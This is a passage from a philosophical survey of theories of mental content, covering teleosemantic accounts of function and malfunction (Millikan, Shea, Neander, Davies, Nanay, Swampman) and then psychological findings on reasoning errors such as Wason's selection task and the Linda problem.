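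Millikan accepts this consequence. She distinguishes the property that a state represents from the property that causes it, and asks how a tortoise could otherwise think of something as food, since it can't see that a plant is nutritious. Carolyn Price defends her by arguing that wanting to avoid predators is a better reason for climbing a hill than wanting to see red. This defence brings the standard of rationality back into the functional view, since Price chooses the content that makes better sense of the behaviour. A scientist who studies vision doesn't need to choose that way, because she wants to know how the animal picks out its target, and red is the more useful answer to that question.

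Nicholas Shea's 2018 theory begins with a system's *task functions* and focuses less on any single producer or consumer. Task functions are outcomes that the system achieves robustly and that something has stabilised. An outcome is robust if the system produces it in response to a range of inputs and in a range of circumstances. Natural selection, learning or the outcome's contribution to the individual's survival can stabilise it. The system must also produce the outcome through internal states that stand in useful relations to the world, either by carrying information about it or by sharing its structure, as a map does.

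A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature falls doesn't meet the first condition, but one that also closes them when the light fades barely meets it. Some critics therefore think that Shea's requirements are too weak. An advantage of his account is that it applies to brains whose parts are too interconnected to divide neatly into producers and consumers.

### Errors without malfunctions

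All these theorists distinguish a broken mechanism from a false state. The four possible combinations are easiest to see with a state that represents a surface as red:

| | True state | False state |
|---|---|---|
| Working mechanism | A person with healthy eyes sees a ripe tomato in daylight as red. | A person with healthy eyes sees a white wall as red, because a red light is shining on it. |
| Broken mechanism | A person whose damaged eyes make everything look red looks at a ripe tomato. | A person whose damaged retina makes green things look red looks at a leaf. |

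The two false states come from Rubner's discussion. The person with the damaged retina is in the same position as the driver whose injury made her misread the fuel gauge. In the case of the white wall, the eyes are healthy. They fail, in a sense, because they don't produce a state that matches the wall, but they would if someone switched on a white light. A sperm that never reaches an egg also fails to do what it is for without being defective.

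The stereoscope, which makes flat pictures look deep, is harder to classify. Rubner is willing to say that the viewer's state malfunctions, since nobody's visual system can detect depth through a stereoscope. But this seems an odd use of "malfunction", because the viewer doesn't need medical treatment. The red light is a clearer example of error without malfunction, because coloured light also occurs in people's ordinary surroundings.

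A person to whom everything looks red isn't detecting the colour of a tomato when she looks at one. Her state still represents the tomato as red, and since the tomato is red, the state is true. If she spent her life among tomatoes, she might never make a mistake about their colour. So a record of true or false states doesn't by itself show whether a mechanism is sound. To find out, an investigator has to know how the mechanism would respond to other things, in the conditions for which selection favoured it.

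### Beliefs that nobody has had before

Suppose a woman is the first person to believe that play-dough is stuck to her computer mouse. No earlier belief of that kind helped anyone do anything, so it is hard to see how selection could have given her belief a function. Kingsbury explains Millikan's answer by comparing the belief to a pattern on a chameleon's skin.

The function of the mechanism that changes a chameleon's colour is to match its skin to whatever it is sitting on, which hides it from predators. On a surface with green and brown blotches, the mechanism's function is therefore to produce green and brown blotches. The resulting pattern inherits the function of hiding the chameleon, even if no chameleon has had that exact pattern before. Millikan calls this a *derived* function. Similarly, the function of the mechanisms that produce beliefs is to produce states that match the world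 and so help people get what they want, and each new belief inherits the function of helping in this way.

This gives the belief a function, but not yet a content. Millikan gets the content from a rule that covers a whole system of states. A honey bee returning from a patch of flowers performs a dance whose direction and duration guide other bees to the flowers. Suppose for simplicity that each second of dancing corresponds to a kilometre. A dance of 7.3 seconds then represents nectar 7.3 kilometres away, even if no bee has ever danced for exactly that long, because selection favoured bees that followed the rule, and the rule also covers new dances.

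Beliefs are also systematically related. The woman's belief differs from the belief that there is play-dough on the table only in which object the play-dough is believed to be stuck to. If evolution and learning have favoured a rule that links people's beliefs to the world, the rule also covers beliefs that combine familiar parts in new ways. Papineau could say something similar about a man's desire to bury his broken phone under a magnolia.

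The answer is less complete for the parts themselves. It is hard to see how selection could have given anyone the concept of a quark, since quarks are everywhere and so no ancestor could have benefited from locating them. Thoughts about tomorrow raise a different problem, because tomorrow has never caused anything. Millikan's theory of concepts offers a partial answer. She thinks selection has given people general mechanisms for learning to recognise things of various kinds, such as faces, and that such a mechanism can acquire the purpose of recognising a particular face that no ancestor ever saw. Explaining how people think about quarks or democracy would take much more. No other naturalistic theory has explained this either, but the functional view doesn't yet explain all human belief.

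### Useful false beliefs

The functional view doesn't imply that most beliefs are true, so Millikan can accept Stich's example of the animal that avoids ten kinds of berry when only two are poisonous. If avoiding berries helped such animals only when the berries were poisonous, then the state that makes them stay away means "poisonous" and is false of the eight harmless kinds. She also has a reason to reject the description Dennett would favour, on which the animal believes only that the berries *might* be poisonous, because actual poison, not the possibility of it, made avoidance worthwhile.

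Other false beliefs seem to help people whether or not there is any truth in them. Slightly exaggerated beliefs about their own abilities and popularity can make people happier, better at coping with stress and even better at what they do. Kingsbury supposes for the sake of argument that natural selection favoured the tendency to form such beliefs. The belief that I am good at something would then succeed by making me confident, which it can do even if I'm not good at it. So we seemingly couldn't discover its content by asking what has to be true for it to succeed.

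One reply is that such a belief helps only by making people feel good, and that nothing uses it as a representation. Kingsbury doesn't think this covers every case. Women who have given birth are said to remember it as less painful than it was. If this makes them more willing to have another child, selection might have favoured it. A woman deciding whether to have another child also treats her belief about the pain as information and reasons from it.

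Kingsbury's better reply is that this belief gets its content from its place in a system that includes the woman's other beliefs about childbirth and her beliefs about headaches and burns. The rule that links those beliefs to the world also assigns a content to this one, and by that rule it is false. Its usefulness doesn't depend on its being false, since it would encourage her just as much if childbirth were fairly painless. So a mechanism can do exactly what selection favoured it for and still produce a false belief, even without unusual conditions such as a red light.

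A false belief can get its content from a system that has often been right, but it is less clear what would give content to a system that had always been wrong. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, raises this difficulty for Dretske, Fodor and Millikan. If nothing really has the colours that people see, everyone's experiences of colour have always been false in the same way. But a theory that gets content from past success tends to imply that the experiences represent whatever surfaces they helped people to recognise, which would make them true. Mendelovici counts this strongly against such theories. A defender could reply that we have no independent way of knowing that the experiences represent something that doesn't exist, but insisting on this means giving up the possibility that everyone has always been wrong about colour,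 which many people find easy to understand.

### Whether functions tell anyone what to do

When functional theorists say that a heart *ought* to pump blood, they mean that hearts exist because earlier hearts pumped blood. Millikan and others call such facts biological norms, but a norm in this sense only distinguishes working from not working. It isn't an instruction, and neither was Dennett's "ought", which referred to good design.

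In *Normativity and Judgement* (Papineau and Tanney, 1999), Papineau argues that a biological function doesn't by itself imply that anyone ought to do anything. His knuckles, he says, may well have evolved for hitting people, but it doesn't follow that he ought to hit anyone. Likewise, he thinks that even if our beliefs evolved to match the world, that alone gives nobody a reason to believe what is true.

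Papineau thinks people ought to reason carefully only because they have some other reason to value the truth. Often they need the truth to get what they want, and sometimes it matters morally, as with the dangers of smoking. Sometimes neither applies. Papineau sees nothing wrong, for example, with an elderly man avoiding all evidence about his risk of cancer when he can do nothing about it and knows the evidence would upset him.

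Davidson's view seems to imply that the man has at least some reason to look at the evidence, whatever he wants and whatever morality requires, because a state counts as a belief partly because its owner ought to form it in response to evidence. Papineau finds it hard to see where such a reason could come from. He admits that this won't persuade his opponents, who can insist that the "ought" of belief is different from other kinds of "ought". His point about animals and small children is harder for them to answer. A toddler who looks for a toy under the bed seems to believe that it is there, long before she could follow any rule about evidence. The functional view allows her to have that belief before she learns about evidence.

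Both Dennett and the functional theorist can say that the driver who miscalculated her range got the wrong answer. But if Papineau is right, her reason to check her arithmetic is that she doesn't want to run out of petrol.

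## Whether functions and malfunctions are facts, and how precisely they fix content

On the functional view, the injured driver's state represents the needle as being at three-quarters because her visual system has the function of registering where needles stand. This explains her belief only if we can find out what her visual system is for without first deciding what it would make sense for her to believe. Dennett thought we couldn't, because he held that biologists assign functions by assuming good design, much as people assign beliefs by assuming rationality. If he was right, the functional view is a version of the normative view and has the same problems.

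### A coin-testing machine in Panama

Dennett's argument starts with an American drinks machine that tests coins. When someone puts in a quarter, the machine enters a certain state and accepts the coin. Some worthless metal discs put it into the same state by the same laws of physics. Accepting a disc counts as a mistake only because the people who built and use the machine wanted it to accept quarters.

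Suppose the machine goes to Panama. American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984 from the same stock as US quarters, and a standard vending machine accepts both. The holder of the Panamanian Pepsi-Cola franchise chooses the machine because it will accept quarter-balboas. Nothing inside it has changed, but the state that used to mean "US quarter" now means "quarter-balboa", and accepting a US quarter is now a mistake. Dennett thought that if the machine had reached Panama through a shipping error, its first acceptance of a quarter-balboa would have meant nothing, but its later states would have meant something once somebody had noticed that the machine was useful and begun using it.

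Few philosophers object to this, because it is only about a machine. When Dennett raised the example with Fodor, Fodor replied that it was irrelevant. He thought a machine's states mean something only because of what people use them for, whereas a person's thoughts have a meaning of their own. In *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality* (1993), Dennett explained that he chose such a simple device so that nobody would argue about how to describe it. He challenged his opponents to show that something else fixes meaning in more complicated cases, and he didn't think they could.

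In one of Dennett's more complicated cases, you want to see the year 2401 and can do so only by sleeping until then in a capsule. You build a robot to carry the capsule, find energy and avoid danger. Because you will be unconscious, the robot has to make its own plans and perhaps bargain with other robots, one of which might even talk it into abandoning you. By Fodor's standard, the robot's states still mean only what your purposes make them mean. But the biologist Richard Dawkins had described living things as survival machines for their genes. If he was right, we are related to our genes much as the robot is to you, and Dennett concluded that our thoughts get their meaning the same way the robot's states do.

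A functional theorist could accept most of this, but Dennett's next step is controversial. Nobody wrote down what any organ is for, so he thought that a biologist has to work it out by asking what a good designer would have wanted. His example came from Valentino Braitenberg, who wondered why so many animals, from fish to human beings, have circuits that detect vertical symmetry. Before there were churches and suspension bridges, almost the only thing that looked vertically symmetrical was another animal facing the viewer. So the signal from these circuits means roughly "someone is looking at you", which matters to a fish because the other animal may be a predator. We reach this answer by asking what good the signal does. Dennett thought there was no deeper fact behind it, so that if two answers make equally good sense of an organ, neither is the right one.

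### The forest and the topsoil

Fodor and Lepore reply that adopting a stance can't create facts or make them disappear. Suppose an ecologist says that the function of forest cover is to stop topsoil from washing away, since without the forest there would be no topsoil. If ecology supports claims of this kind, then what forest cover is for is a matter of fact. If it doesn't, we can't give the forest a function by telling a story in which Father Erosion wants to wash the soil away and the Tree Fairy wants to stop him. Fodor and Lepore think that talk about what "Mother Nature" wanted is no different, because whether natural selection favoured hearts for pumping doesn't depend on the stance we adopt.

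Dennett defends talk of selection as a designer by arguing that biologists can't do without it. Ringen had argued that they can establish what selection favoured a trait for without such talk, and gave the example of snails whose parasites castrate them. He thought that principles of good design predict that the snails will evolve the best response. Dennett replied that these principles don't predict whether the snails will evolve it, because the snails might instead die out along with their parasites, or the two might coexist indefinitely. We can say why a response was good only after it has evolved.

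This describes how biologists find out what a trait is for, not what makes their answer true. Someone can reach an answer by thinking about good design, even if what makes it true is what happened to the snails' ancestors.

Even the Panama story depends on a fact of this kind, since the meaning of the machine's state depends on whether the franchise-holder chose the machine for its ability to accept balboas. Dennett tried to forestall this objection by saying that the franchise-holder might be a fool. Someone might also set out to make a pocket watch and produce something useless as a watch but superb as a paperweight. But this shows only that a thing can be bad at what its maker wanted and good at something else. *The Metaphysics of Malfunction* defends realism even about artefacts. On its account, a telephone has an intended function, and when it breaks, the malfunction is part of reality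 and not just of our concepts. The function depends on the intentions of the people who made the telephone, not those of whoever interprets it later.

Fodor and Lepore are right that a creature's history doesn't depend on anyone's stance, but that doesn't mean the history picks out a single function. They themselves point out that we can't conclude that selection favoured sheep for their stupidity just because sheep are stupid and selection produced them. Someone has to work out which of an animal's features led to its selection, and sometimes several did so together.

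### Fly, food or small dark moving thing

A frog that snaps at a lead pellet has made a mistake if the state that triggers its tongue means "fly" or "food", but not if it means "small, dark and moving". On Millikan's theory the state means "food", while on Neander's it means "small, dark and moving".

Fodor doubted that natural selection could decide between such answers. He imagined a place where all flies, and only flies, are small, dark and moving. There, snapping at flies helped ancestral frogs exactly as much as snapping at small, dark, moving things, because every snap at one was a snap at the other.

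The problem remains even if the pond also contains specks of dirt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why, using the example of antelopes in which selection favoured a new form of haemoglobin. It took up more oxygen, so the antelopes could move to higher ground, where the summer pasture was richer. The better food made them healthier and more likely to escape predators, and they left more offspring. These effects all help to explain why the new haemoglobin spread, so each could count as its function. The frog's detector has a similar history. It responded to small dark moving things, which helped frogs to catch them and so get food. Neander bases the detector's content on the beginning of this chain, and Millikan bases it on a later stage.

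Both choices have drawbacks. A fly helped an ancestral frog only if it wasn't infected and there was no crow nearby. Critics say that on Millikan's theory the frog's state should therefore mean something like "uninfected food with no crow about". Millikan replies that the state could mean this only if the frog's eye could pick up signs of infection and crows, which it can't. But a small dark shape is a sign of food only because it makes food more probable, and it makes uninfected food more probable too. Millikan therefore needs a stricter account of what counts as a sign. Neander doesn't have this problem, since frogs' eyes have never responded to infection, but she has to accept that a healthy frog could fill its stomach with lead pellets without misrepresenting anything.

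Some philosophers have suggested compromises. Nicholas Agar thinks the state means "small, dark, moving food", which includes everything that helped to explain why the detector was selected. Manolo Martínez thinks it means something like "fly", because flies are the natural kind that explains why being small, dark and moving so often goes with being nutritious.

Dennett thought that there was no single right answer and that this did no harm. He pointed out that we can always explain away a mistake by adding an "or" to what a state means. If the frog snaps at a pellet, we can say that its state means "fly or pellet", and we can keep adding alternatives until the frog can't make mistakes at all. To avoid this, we have to assume something about what the state is for, and more than one assumption may be reasonable.

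According to the encyclopedia, Bergman (2021) accepts that the content is indeterminate but compares this to ordinary vagueness. People can disagree about whether a man of average height is tall without doubting that basketball players are. Similarly, all the proposed contents are true when the frog snaps at a healthy fly, and only in cases like pellets are some true and others false. Bergman also sees good reasons to think the problem doesn't spread to human beliefs.

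Dennett thought that this indeterminacy extends to what people mean by their words. He imagined people who use the word "glug" for an explosive gas they sometimes find in their marshes, all of which has been methane. When we show them acetylene, they call it glug too. They are wrong if "glug" means methane, and right if it means any gas of that general kind. Dennett said that nothing in their past behaviour or present dispositions decides which of these it means, and that there is no further fact to discover.

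He may well be right about "glug", but these people definitely believe that glug explodes and that there is some in the marsh. It would be wrong to say that they believe the marsh is full of flies. Similarly, perhaps nothing determines whether the driver's word "petrol" would cover some new fuel she has never heard of, but she still falsely believes that her tank is three-quarters full.

The frog's case is also hard to settle on the normative view, because Stich's doubts about what anyone ought to believe apply to frogs too. If the frog ought to believe only what is true, when it meets a pellet it ought to believe that a small dark moving thing is in front of it. If it ought to have whichever belief helps it survive, "food" seems better, since it needs food. If it ought to believe what its evidence supports, the answer depends on how common pellets are in its pond, and perhaps on whether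 frogs can weigh evidence at all.

### A man with no history

Davidson (1987) imagined Swampman, an exact physical copy of Davidson formed when particles collide by chance. Swampman makes the noises Davidson would have made, and Davidson's friends and family don't notice the difference. But Swampman has no ancestors and has never learned anything, so on the usual functional view, his heart isn't for pumping and his brain states have no content. On this view, he may say he is hungry and walk to the fridge, but he neither wants food nor believes there is any.

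Davidson raised the case as a possible problem for his own theory, on which a person's thoughts also depend on her past, though not on natural selection. Other versions of the views seem to allow that Swampman has beliefs. Dennett's 1981 test requires only that the intentional stance reliably predict his behaviour, and it would. On Stich's view, Swampman's states have the same pattern of causes and effects as Davidson's, which may make them similar enough for most purposes. They are less similar in reference, since Swampman has never met the people whose names he uses.

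Rubner discusses a similar example in which the whole world, rather than a single strange individual, came into existence five minutes ago. On the historical account, nobody's heart would have a function, yet it seems natural to say that hearts would still be for pumping blood.

Neander replies that we are misled by habit. In nature, anything as intricate as an eye is the result of selection, so we automatically assume that anything that looks designed has a function. This habit works well in real life but fails in an imaginary case where the eye formed by accident.

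This is fairly convincing for eyes but less so for thoughts. Many philosophers believe that whether someone is conscious depends only on her present physical state. If so, Swampman is conscious whenever Davidson would have been. When he looks at a tomato, it seems to him that there is something red, and that looks like a state with content. Dretske responded by denying that consciousness depends only on a person's present state. Neander and Papineau suggest instead that a being could be conscious without having any states with content.

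Millikan and Neander also compare belief to water. In 1700 people could easily have imagined water that wasn't H₂O, but such a thing is impossible, because water is H₂O. Perhaps a Swampman with beliefs is impossible in the same way. But chemists could set aside intuitions about imaginary liquids because they had independent evidence about the composition of water. To dismiss our intuitions about Swampman with equal confidence, we would need a functional theory that gave clear and convincing answers about actual creatures, and philosophers still disagree about what the frog represents.

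Papineau answers more modestly that teleosemantics is about the actual world, where beliefs depend on selection, and that it doesn't matter if beliefs could have existed without it. Schulte objects that this gives up too much, because if there could be beliefs without selected functions, it is hard to maintain that having such functions is what makes something a belief.

Most functional theorists can at least say that Swampman won't stay in this condition for long. Some of his states could acquire functions as he learned from experience. On Shea's theory, states can also acquire them by contributing to his survival. But it would still be odd if he said the same things and walked to the same fridge every day for a week, and only began to believe there was food inside towards the end.

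### Whether a selected function can fail

Functional theorists say that a damaged heart still has the function of pumping because earlier hearts pumped. Paul Sheldon Davies (2000) argued that they aren't entitled to say this. Sullivan-Bissett (2016), in *Malfunction Defended*, explains Davies's argument with the peppered moths near Manchester. Before 1850, pale lichen covered the tree trunks there, and 99 per cent of the moths had pale wings that hid them from birds. Factory soot then killed the lichen and darkened the trunks, and by the end of the century 99 per cent of the moths had dark wings.

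Wing colour is a broad type that includes both pale wings and dark ones. Natural selection didn't favour wing colour in general. It favoured dark wings, so they form a narrower, selected type. Davies's argument can then be set out in four steps:

1. Selection favours items that have a particular useful property, such as hearts that can pump.
2. The selected type contains only items with that property. A pale wing isn't a defective dark wing, because it isn't a dark wing at all.
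3. A heart that can't pump lacks the property that defines the selected type.
4. Such a heart therefore doesn't belong to the selected type, so it doesn't have the function of pumping and can't be malfunctioning.

A functional theorist could try to avoid this by assigning the function to the broad type, but then too many things would have it. Pale wings, for example, would have the function of hiding moths on sooty trees.

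If Davies is right, the injured driver's visual system isn't malfunctioning, and it is no longer clear why the state it produces should represent anything. Sullivan-Bissett replies that his argument covers far fewer cases than he claims. The historical conditions for having a function explain why a particular heart exists. A heart that worked for fifty years and was then damaged came to exist in the usual way, so it can meet those conditions. Davies's argument therefore applies only to defects present from birth. The injured driver's visual system can still count as malfunctioning, but that of someone born with a faulty retina might not.

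To deal with defects from birth, Sullivan-Bissett proposes a third type, wider than the selected type and narrower than the broad one. An item can belong to it without being able to perform the function. Ancestry would be a natural way to draw its boundaries. A manuscript copied with a line missing is still a copy of that manuscript, though a bad one. Similarly, a baby's defective heart is a bad copy of hearts that pumped, whereas a pale moth's wings may be good copies of its ancestors' pale wings. This gives the heart a function that it can't perform, without giving pale wings the function of dark ones.

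Millikan responds differently, having come to think that true malfunction is very rare, if it ever happens. Sullivan-Bissett reports Millikan's view that an item usually fails because conditions aren't like those in which its ancestors succeeded. False beliefs are still possible on this view, since a healthy eye can see a white wall as red. But the view makes it harder to distinguish the injured driver from the driver in low sun, because both would have mechanisms in the wrong conditions, even though only the injured driver needs medical treatment.

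### Functions without a history

Nanay (2014), in *Teleosemantics without Etiology*, thinks these difficulties come from making functions depend on history. He also argues that the historical account is circular. On that account, the function of my heart depends on what earlier hearts did, so we need to know which things in my ancestors' bodies were hearts. The obvious answer is that a heart is whatever has the function of pumping blood, but we can't use this answer to explain what functions are. Ancestry may help here too, since we could trace my heart back through the organs it descends from without mentioning pumping, but Nanay doesn't think any such alternative succeeds.

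He proposes that an organ has the function of doing something if doing it *would* contribute to the organism's fitness. He makes this precise using possible worlds, which are ways things could have been. A heart has the function of pumping if there are possible worlds, fairly close to the actual one, in which it pumps and this helps the organism, and if these are closer than any in which it pumps and this doesn't help. A heart that has stopped still has the function, because it would help if it pumped. Ears don't have the function of killing predators by wiggling, because although that would be useful, any world in which it happens is too far from our own.

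One advantage of Nanay's proposal is that Swampman's heart is for pumping from the first moment, because pumping would keep him alive. The proposal also avoids the charge of circularity, because it doesn't require comparing a heart with any others, and it avoids Davies's problem about which type a defective heart belongs to.

But Nanay says that how close a possible world has to be depends on the explanatory context, so a surgeon and an evolutionary biologist might assign different functions to the same organ without either being wrong. The organ's function then depends on who is asking, which restores the role Dennett gives to an interpreter.

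Nanay's theory of content also leaves out beliefs and desires. A belief about how two brands of phone differ may not affect anyone's fitness, so he applies the theory only to what he calls pragmatic representations, which guide actions directly. To pick up a cup, for example, someone has to represent its location, size and weight. Such representations may be all we need to explain how a frog aims its tongue, but they don't establish what the driver believes about her petrol.

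Some cases are awkward even here. Suppose someone throws a hand grenade at Nanay and he catches it. He has represented its size and position correctly, and as a result he dies. Nanay answers that in nearby possible worlds the same information helps him to duck. He also says that in the actual world the representation is malfunctioning, because it is connected to the wrong beliefs or desires. That diagnosis is strange, because the representation made the catch possible. It seems better to say that the representation worked and that the mistake was deciding to catch the grenade.

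Other non-historical theories define an organ's function by how organs of its type typically contribute to fitness. Most sperm never fertilise an egg, but when a sperm does contribute to fitness, it almost always does so by fertilising one. Fertilising eggs is therefore the function of sperm, even in a world that is five minutes old. Rubner points out that these theories face a difficulty if every heart in the world suddenly loses the ability to pump. If we say that the hearts are all malfunctioning, we seem to be relying on what hearts did in the past. If we say that they no longer have the function of pumping, then a disease would stop being a malfunction just because it affected everyone.

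*Dispositionalism and Dysfunction* notes that theories based on what a part can do now help explain how a complicated system works, while historical theories are largely meant to explain why the part exists. A cardiologist may need only the first kind of explanation, but someone who wants to know why a malfunctioning heart is still supposed to pump has more reason to want the second.

### Functions for perception, rationality for belief

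J. R. G. Williams's *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2020) combines the functional and normative views. Functions first determine what a person's perceptions represent and what she is trying to do when she acts. Her beliefs and desires are then those that the best interpretation assigns her, the one that makes her most rational given what she perceives and does. Being rational here requires both consistency and beliefs that her evidence supports. The meanings of words depend in turn on what speakers believe and want.

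The driver who miscalculated shows how this could work. Functions establish what she saw on the dial and that she deliberately drove past the petrol station. We could then interpret her as believing she had ten litres and getting the sum wrong, or as reasoning perfectly from the belief that her tank was much bigger than it is. The second interpretation makes her arithmetic correct, but it gives her a belief that goes against everything she has seen of the car, so it doesn't make her more rational overall.

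Some of Stich's objections don't apply to this theory. Williams doesn't need to claim that people are ideally rational, because the most rational interpretation of a person may still include mistakes. He also doesn't need to assume that natural selection favours true beliefs or good reasoning. Functions may also help with the problem of the puppets that Martians control by radio. If the mechanisms that move a puppet's arms are there to carry out the Martians' intentions, then the puppet's actions are really the Martians' actions, however well we can predict them.

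The theory can also avoid the question of what a frog ought to believe. Perhaps a frog perceives and acts without having any beliefs, and we need only the functional part of the theory to describe it. We would still have to choose between "food" and "small dark moving thing", and Williams can't use norms of rational belief to choose if the frog has no beliefs. Swampman also remains a problem. If functions depend on history, his perceptions and intentions have no content, so the rational part of the theory can't use that content to assign him beliefs.

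Stich's doubt about "ought" is more serious. Dennett used ideas about what someone ought to believe mainly as a guide to attributing beliefs, and took successful prediction to show whether the attributions were right. Williams thinks norms of rationality help to *make* them right. He can narrow the question by asking what a person's evidence supports and ignoring what would help her to survive. That deals with some of Stich's examples, but it doesn't tell us whether William James's experiences supported belief in a personal God. Desires are harder still, as when Brown travels to the Nevada desert and comes home with a spider. He clearly wanted the spider, whether or not there is any sense in which he ought to have wanted it.

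Williams also needs a way to compare kinds of irrationality. When the boy at the lemonade stand gives two cents too little in change, we could say that he subtracted badly or that he believes a quarter is worth 23 cents. The first interpretation is surely right, but it isn't obvious that bad subtraction is less irrational than a strange belief about coins. Stich's customers don't have to make that comparison, because they know they were once bad at subtraction themselves and never thought a quarter was worth 23 cents.

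## What reasoning errors and delusions show about the rival views

When a boy gives a customer two cents too little in change, the customer can put the mistake down to the boy's age. Psychologists have found reasoning errors that are harder to excuse, because most intelligent adults make them repeatedly and in the same way. Psychiatrists meet people who sincerely say that a stranger has replaced their wife. On the normative view, it is hard to explain how anyone who reasons this badly could still have beliefs. The similarity view has more trouble with delusions than with common reasoning errors, because most of us can't imagine sharing the delusions.

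### Four cards and a bank teller

The psychologist Peter Wason devised the selection task, one of the most widely studied tests of reasoning. Stich (1985), in *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?*, describes a version that Wason used with Philip Johnson-Laird. The subject sees four cards, each with one half masked. She has to find out whether every one of these cards with a circle on the left also has a circle on the right. Before removing any masks, she must name exactly which ones she needs to remove.

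| Card | What she can see | Does she need to look under the mask? |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | A circle on the left | Yes. If there is no circle on the right, the rule is false. |
| (b) | No circle on the left | No. The rule doesn't apply to this card. |
| (c) | A circle on the right | No. The rule allows this whatever is on the left. |
| (d) | No circle on the right | Yes. If there is a circle on the left, the rule is false. |

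In one group of 128 university students, only five gave the right answer, (a) and (d). The most common wrong answers were (a) with (c), and (a) alone. Some subjects who had chosen only (a) then took the masks off (a) and (d) and found a circle under each. Many of them agreed that card (d) made the rule false, but still insisted that they had needed to see only (a).

Subjects did just as badly when the rule was about vowels and even numbers. But when the rule was that a sealed envelope must have a fivepenny stamp, 22 out of 24 chose correctly in one experiment, although the logic is the same. Experience seems to explain part of the difference. In 1982 the American psychologists Richard Griggs and James Cox found that the stamp rule didn't help students in Florida, who had never lived with such a rule. Most of them chose correctly when the rule was that beer drinkers must be over a certain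 age.

Tversky and Kahneman (1983) tested whether people respect a basic law of probability in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. Under this law, the *conjunction rule*, two things can't be more probable together than either is alone, or P(A&B) ≤ P(A). Their best-known problem is about Linda, a philosophy graduate who cared deeply about discrimination as a student and joined antinuclear demonstrations. In *Introduction to Cognitive Science*, Rapaport (2007) reprints a version in which people rank eight statements about her by probability. One is that she is a bank teller, and another is that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement.

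If five in every hundred women like Linda are bank tellers, then at most five in every hundred can be feminist bank tellers. But when Tversky and Kahneman asked people to compare just these two descriptions of Linda, 85 per cent said the feminist bank teller was more likely, according to Charness, Karni and Levin (2010). Tversky and Kahneman argued that people judge probability by *representativeness*, or how closely someone fits a stereotype, and Linda seems like a feminist but not much like a bank teller.

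Tversky and Kahneman found that people make this mistake much less often when the problem is about numbers of people rather than probabilities. Charness and colleagues found fewer mistakes when they paid a little for correct answers, and far fewer when people could discuss the problem in groups of three.

Stich's other example doesn't depend on a tricky question. Ross, Lepper and colleagues asked people to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, and gave them false reports that they were doing very well, very badly or about average. The experimenters then admitted they had decided on the reports in advance, and showed each person the instruction sheet that had assigned her to a group. People told they were doing well still rated their ability higher than the average group did, and those told they were doing badly rated it lower.

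### Whether anyone can infer irrationally

Stich had warned in "Dennett on Intentional Systems" that this kind of research would "wither and die" if psychologists adopted Dennett's notion of belief. His 1985 paper gives his reason. If only rational systems have beliefs, a system that infers irrationally has none. But to infer is to form new beliefs, so a system without beliefs doesn't infer. So nobody could infer irrationally, and no experiment could show that people do.

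Stich thinks this is plainly wrong about Wason's subjects. They understand the problem, believe they need to see (a) and (c), and defend this belief with some vigour.

Stich's argument is decisive against the hard line but weaker against the soft line, which lets a psychologist say that the subject understood the cards and reasoned badly. However, the soft line leaves open his question of why rationality should have a special place in the account.

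The Oxford philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen suggested an explanation in *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (1981). He borrowed a distinction from linguistics between *competence*, which is a person's underlying knowledge of the rules, and *performance*, which is what she does on a given occasion. A tired speaker may produce an ungrammatical sentence, but she still knows the grammar of her language. Cohen thought that mistakes in reasoning are likewise failures of performance, caused by such things as inattention or limited memory. He argued that normal people's competence in reasoning must be rational, for the following reason:

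1. To find out how people ought to reason, we have to start from intuitions about which particular inferences are good ones.
2. We then look for the simplest set of principles that fits most of these intuitions, and treat the rest as exceptions.
3. A psychologist who wanted to describe people's competence in reasoning would start from the same intuitions and simplify them in the same way.
4. She would therefore arrive at the same principles, so people's competence can't differ from how they ought to reason.

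Stich objects that Cohen assumes everyone has the same competence. A Frenchman and a Korean have very different linguistic competences, and people might also differ in which inferences seem right to them. Cohen's method would then produce several theories of how to reason, with no way to choose between them. If each theory were right for the people it describes, a stupid inference would be a good one for anybody whose competence was stupid enough. A majority vote wouldn't settle the matter either. Most people fail to expect that an unusually good result will probably be followed by a more ordinary one, and Stich thinks they are simply wrong. He suggests that when we criticise someone's reasoning, we defer to the intuitions of experts.

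There is some evidence that people know more about good reasoning than their answers suggest. Dawes (2000), in *A theory of irrationality as a "reasonable" response to an incomplete specification*, says that people are bad at producing logical conclusions but impressively good at recognising them. He suggests that they often go wrong because they represent only part of the problem. This fits Cohen's account fairly well, but it doesn't fit the subjects who saw that card (d) broke the rule and still denied that they had needed to look at it.

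### Whether the subjects answered a different question

Someone who seems irrational may only be acting on a false belief. Bielecka and Miłkowski (2024), in *Representationalism and rationality*, give the example of Alice, who waits at a bus stop without knowing that the bus company cancelled the service the day before. She isn't being irrational, because she thinks the bus is coming. A normative theorist might similarly say that subjects in these experiments reason well about a problem they have misunderstood.

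For example, they might take Wason's "if" to mean "if and only if". A circle on either side would then require a circle on the other, so any of the four cards could break the rule. In that case they should choose all four, which isn't a common answer.

In 1994, Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater offered a better explanation, arguing that people treat the task as a search for evidence about a general rule, as a scientist might. If circles are rare, looking under (a) and (c) is a sensible way to find out whether circles tend to go together. This explains the most common answer, although the experimenters had asked only about the four cards on the table.

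In Linda's case, people who see both statements might take "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she is a bank teller and *not* a feminist. Collins, in *Debating the conjunction fallacy*, quotes a reply based on another experiment, in which Tversky and Kahneman gave 86 people five statements to rank by probability. Each person saw only one of the two statements about bank tellers. The feminist bank teller had an average rank of 3.3 and the plain bank teller 4.4, where 1 is the most probable. Since these people couldn't compare the two statements, the misreading can't be the whole explanation.

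But this experiment is weaker evidence that any one person has incoherent beliefs. No participant considered both statements, so none of them said that Linda was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. The experiment shows that people judge by resemblance, and that anyone who did so consistently would eventually break the conjunction rule. Dennett could accept this as a fact about how people are designed. It is harder for him to explain the 85 per cent who chose "feminist bank teller" when they compared the two statements directly, unless all of them misread the question.

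Misreading the question doesn't explain the results of the suicide note experiment. When the subjects rated their own ability, they understood what the experimenters were asking, and they had already seen the sheet showing that their scores were meaningless.

Cohen's distinction can explain these ratings, since a person may know that discredited evidence is worthless and still fail to act on that knowledge. But it doesn't rescue Dennett's first rule, which is about the beliefs people actually have. A woman who believes without reason that she is good at recognising suicide notes has a belief she ought not to have, whether the fault lies in her competence or her performance.

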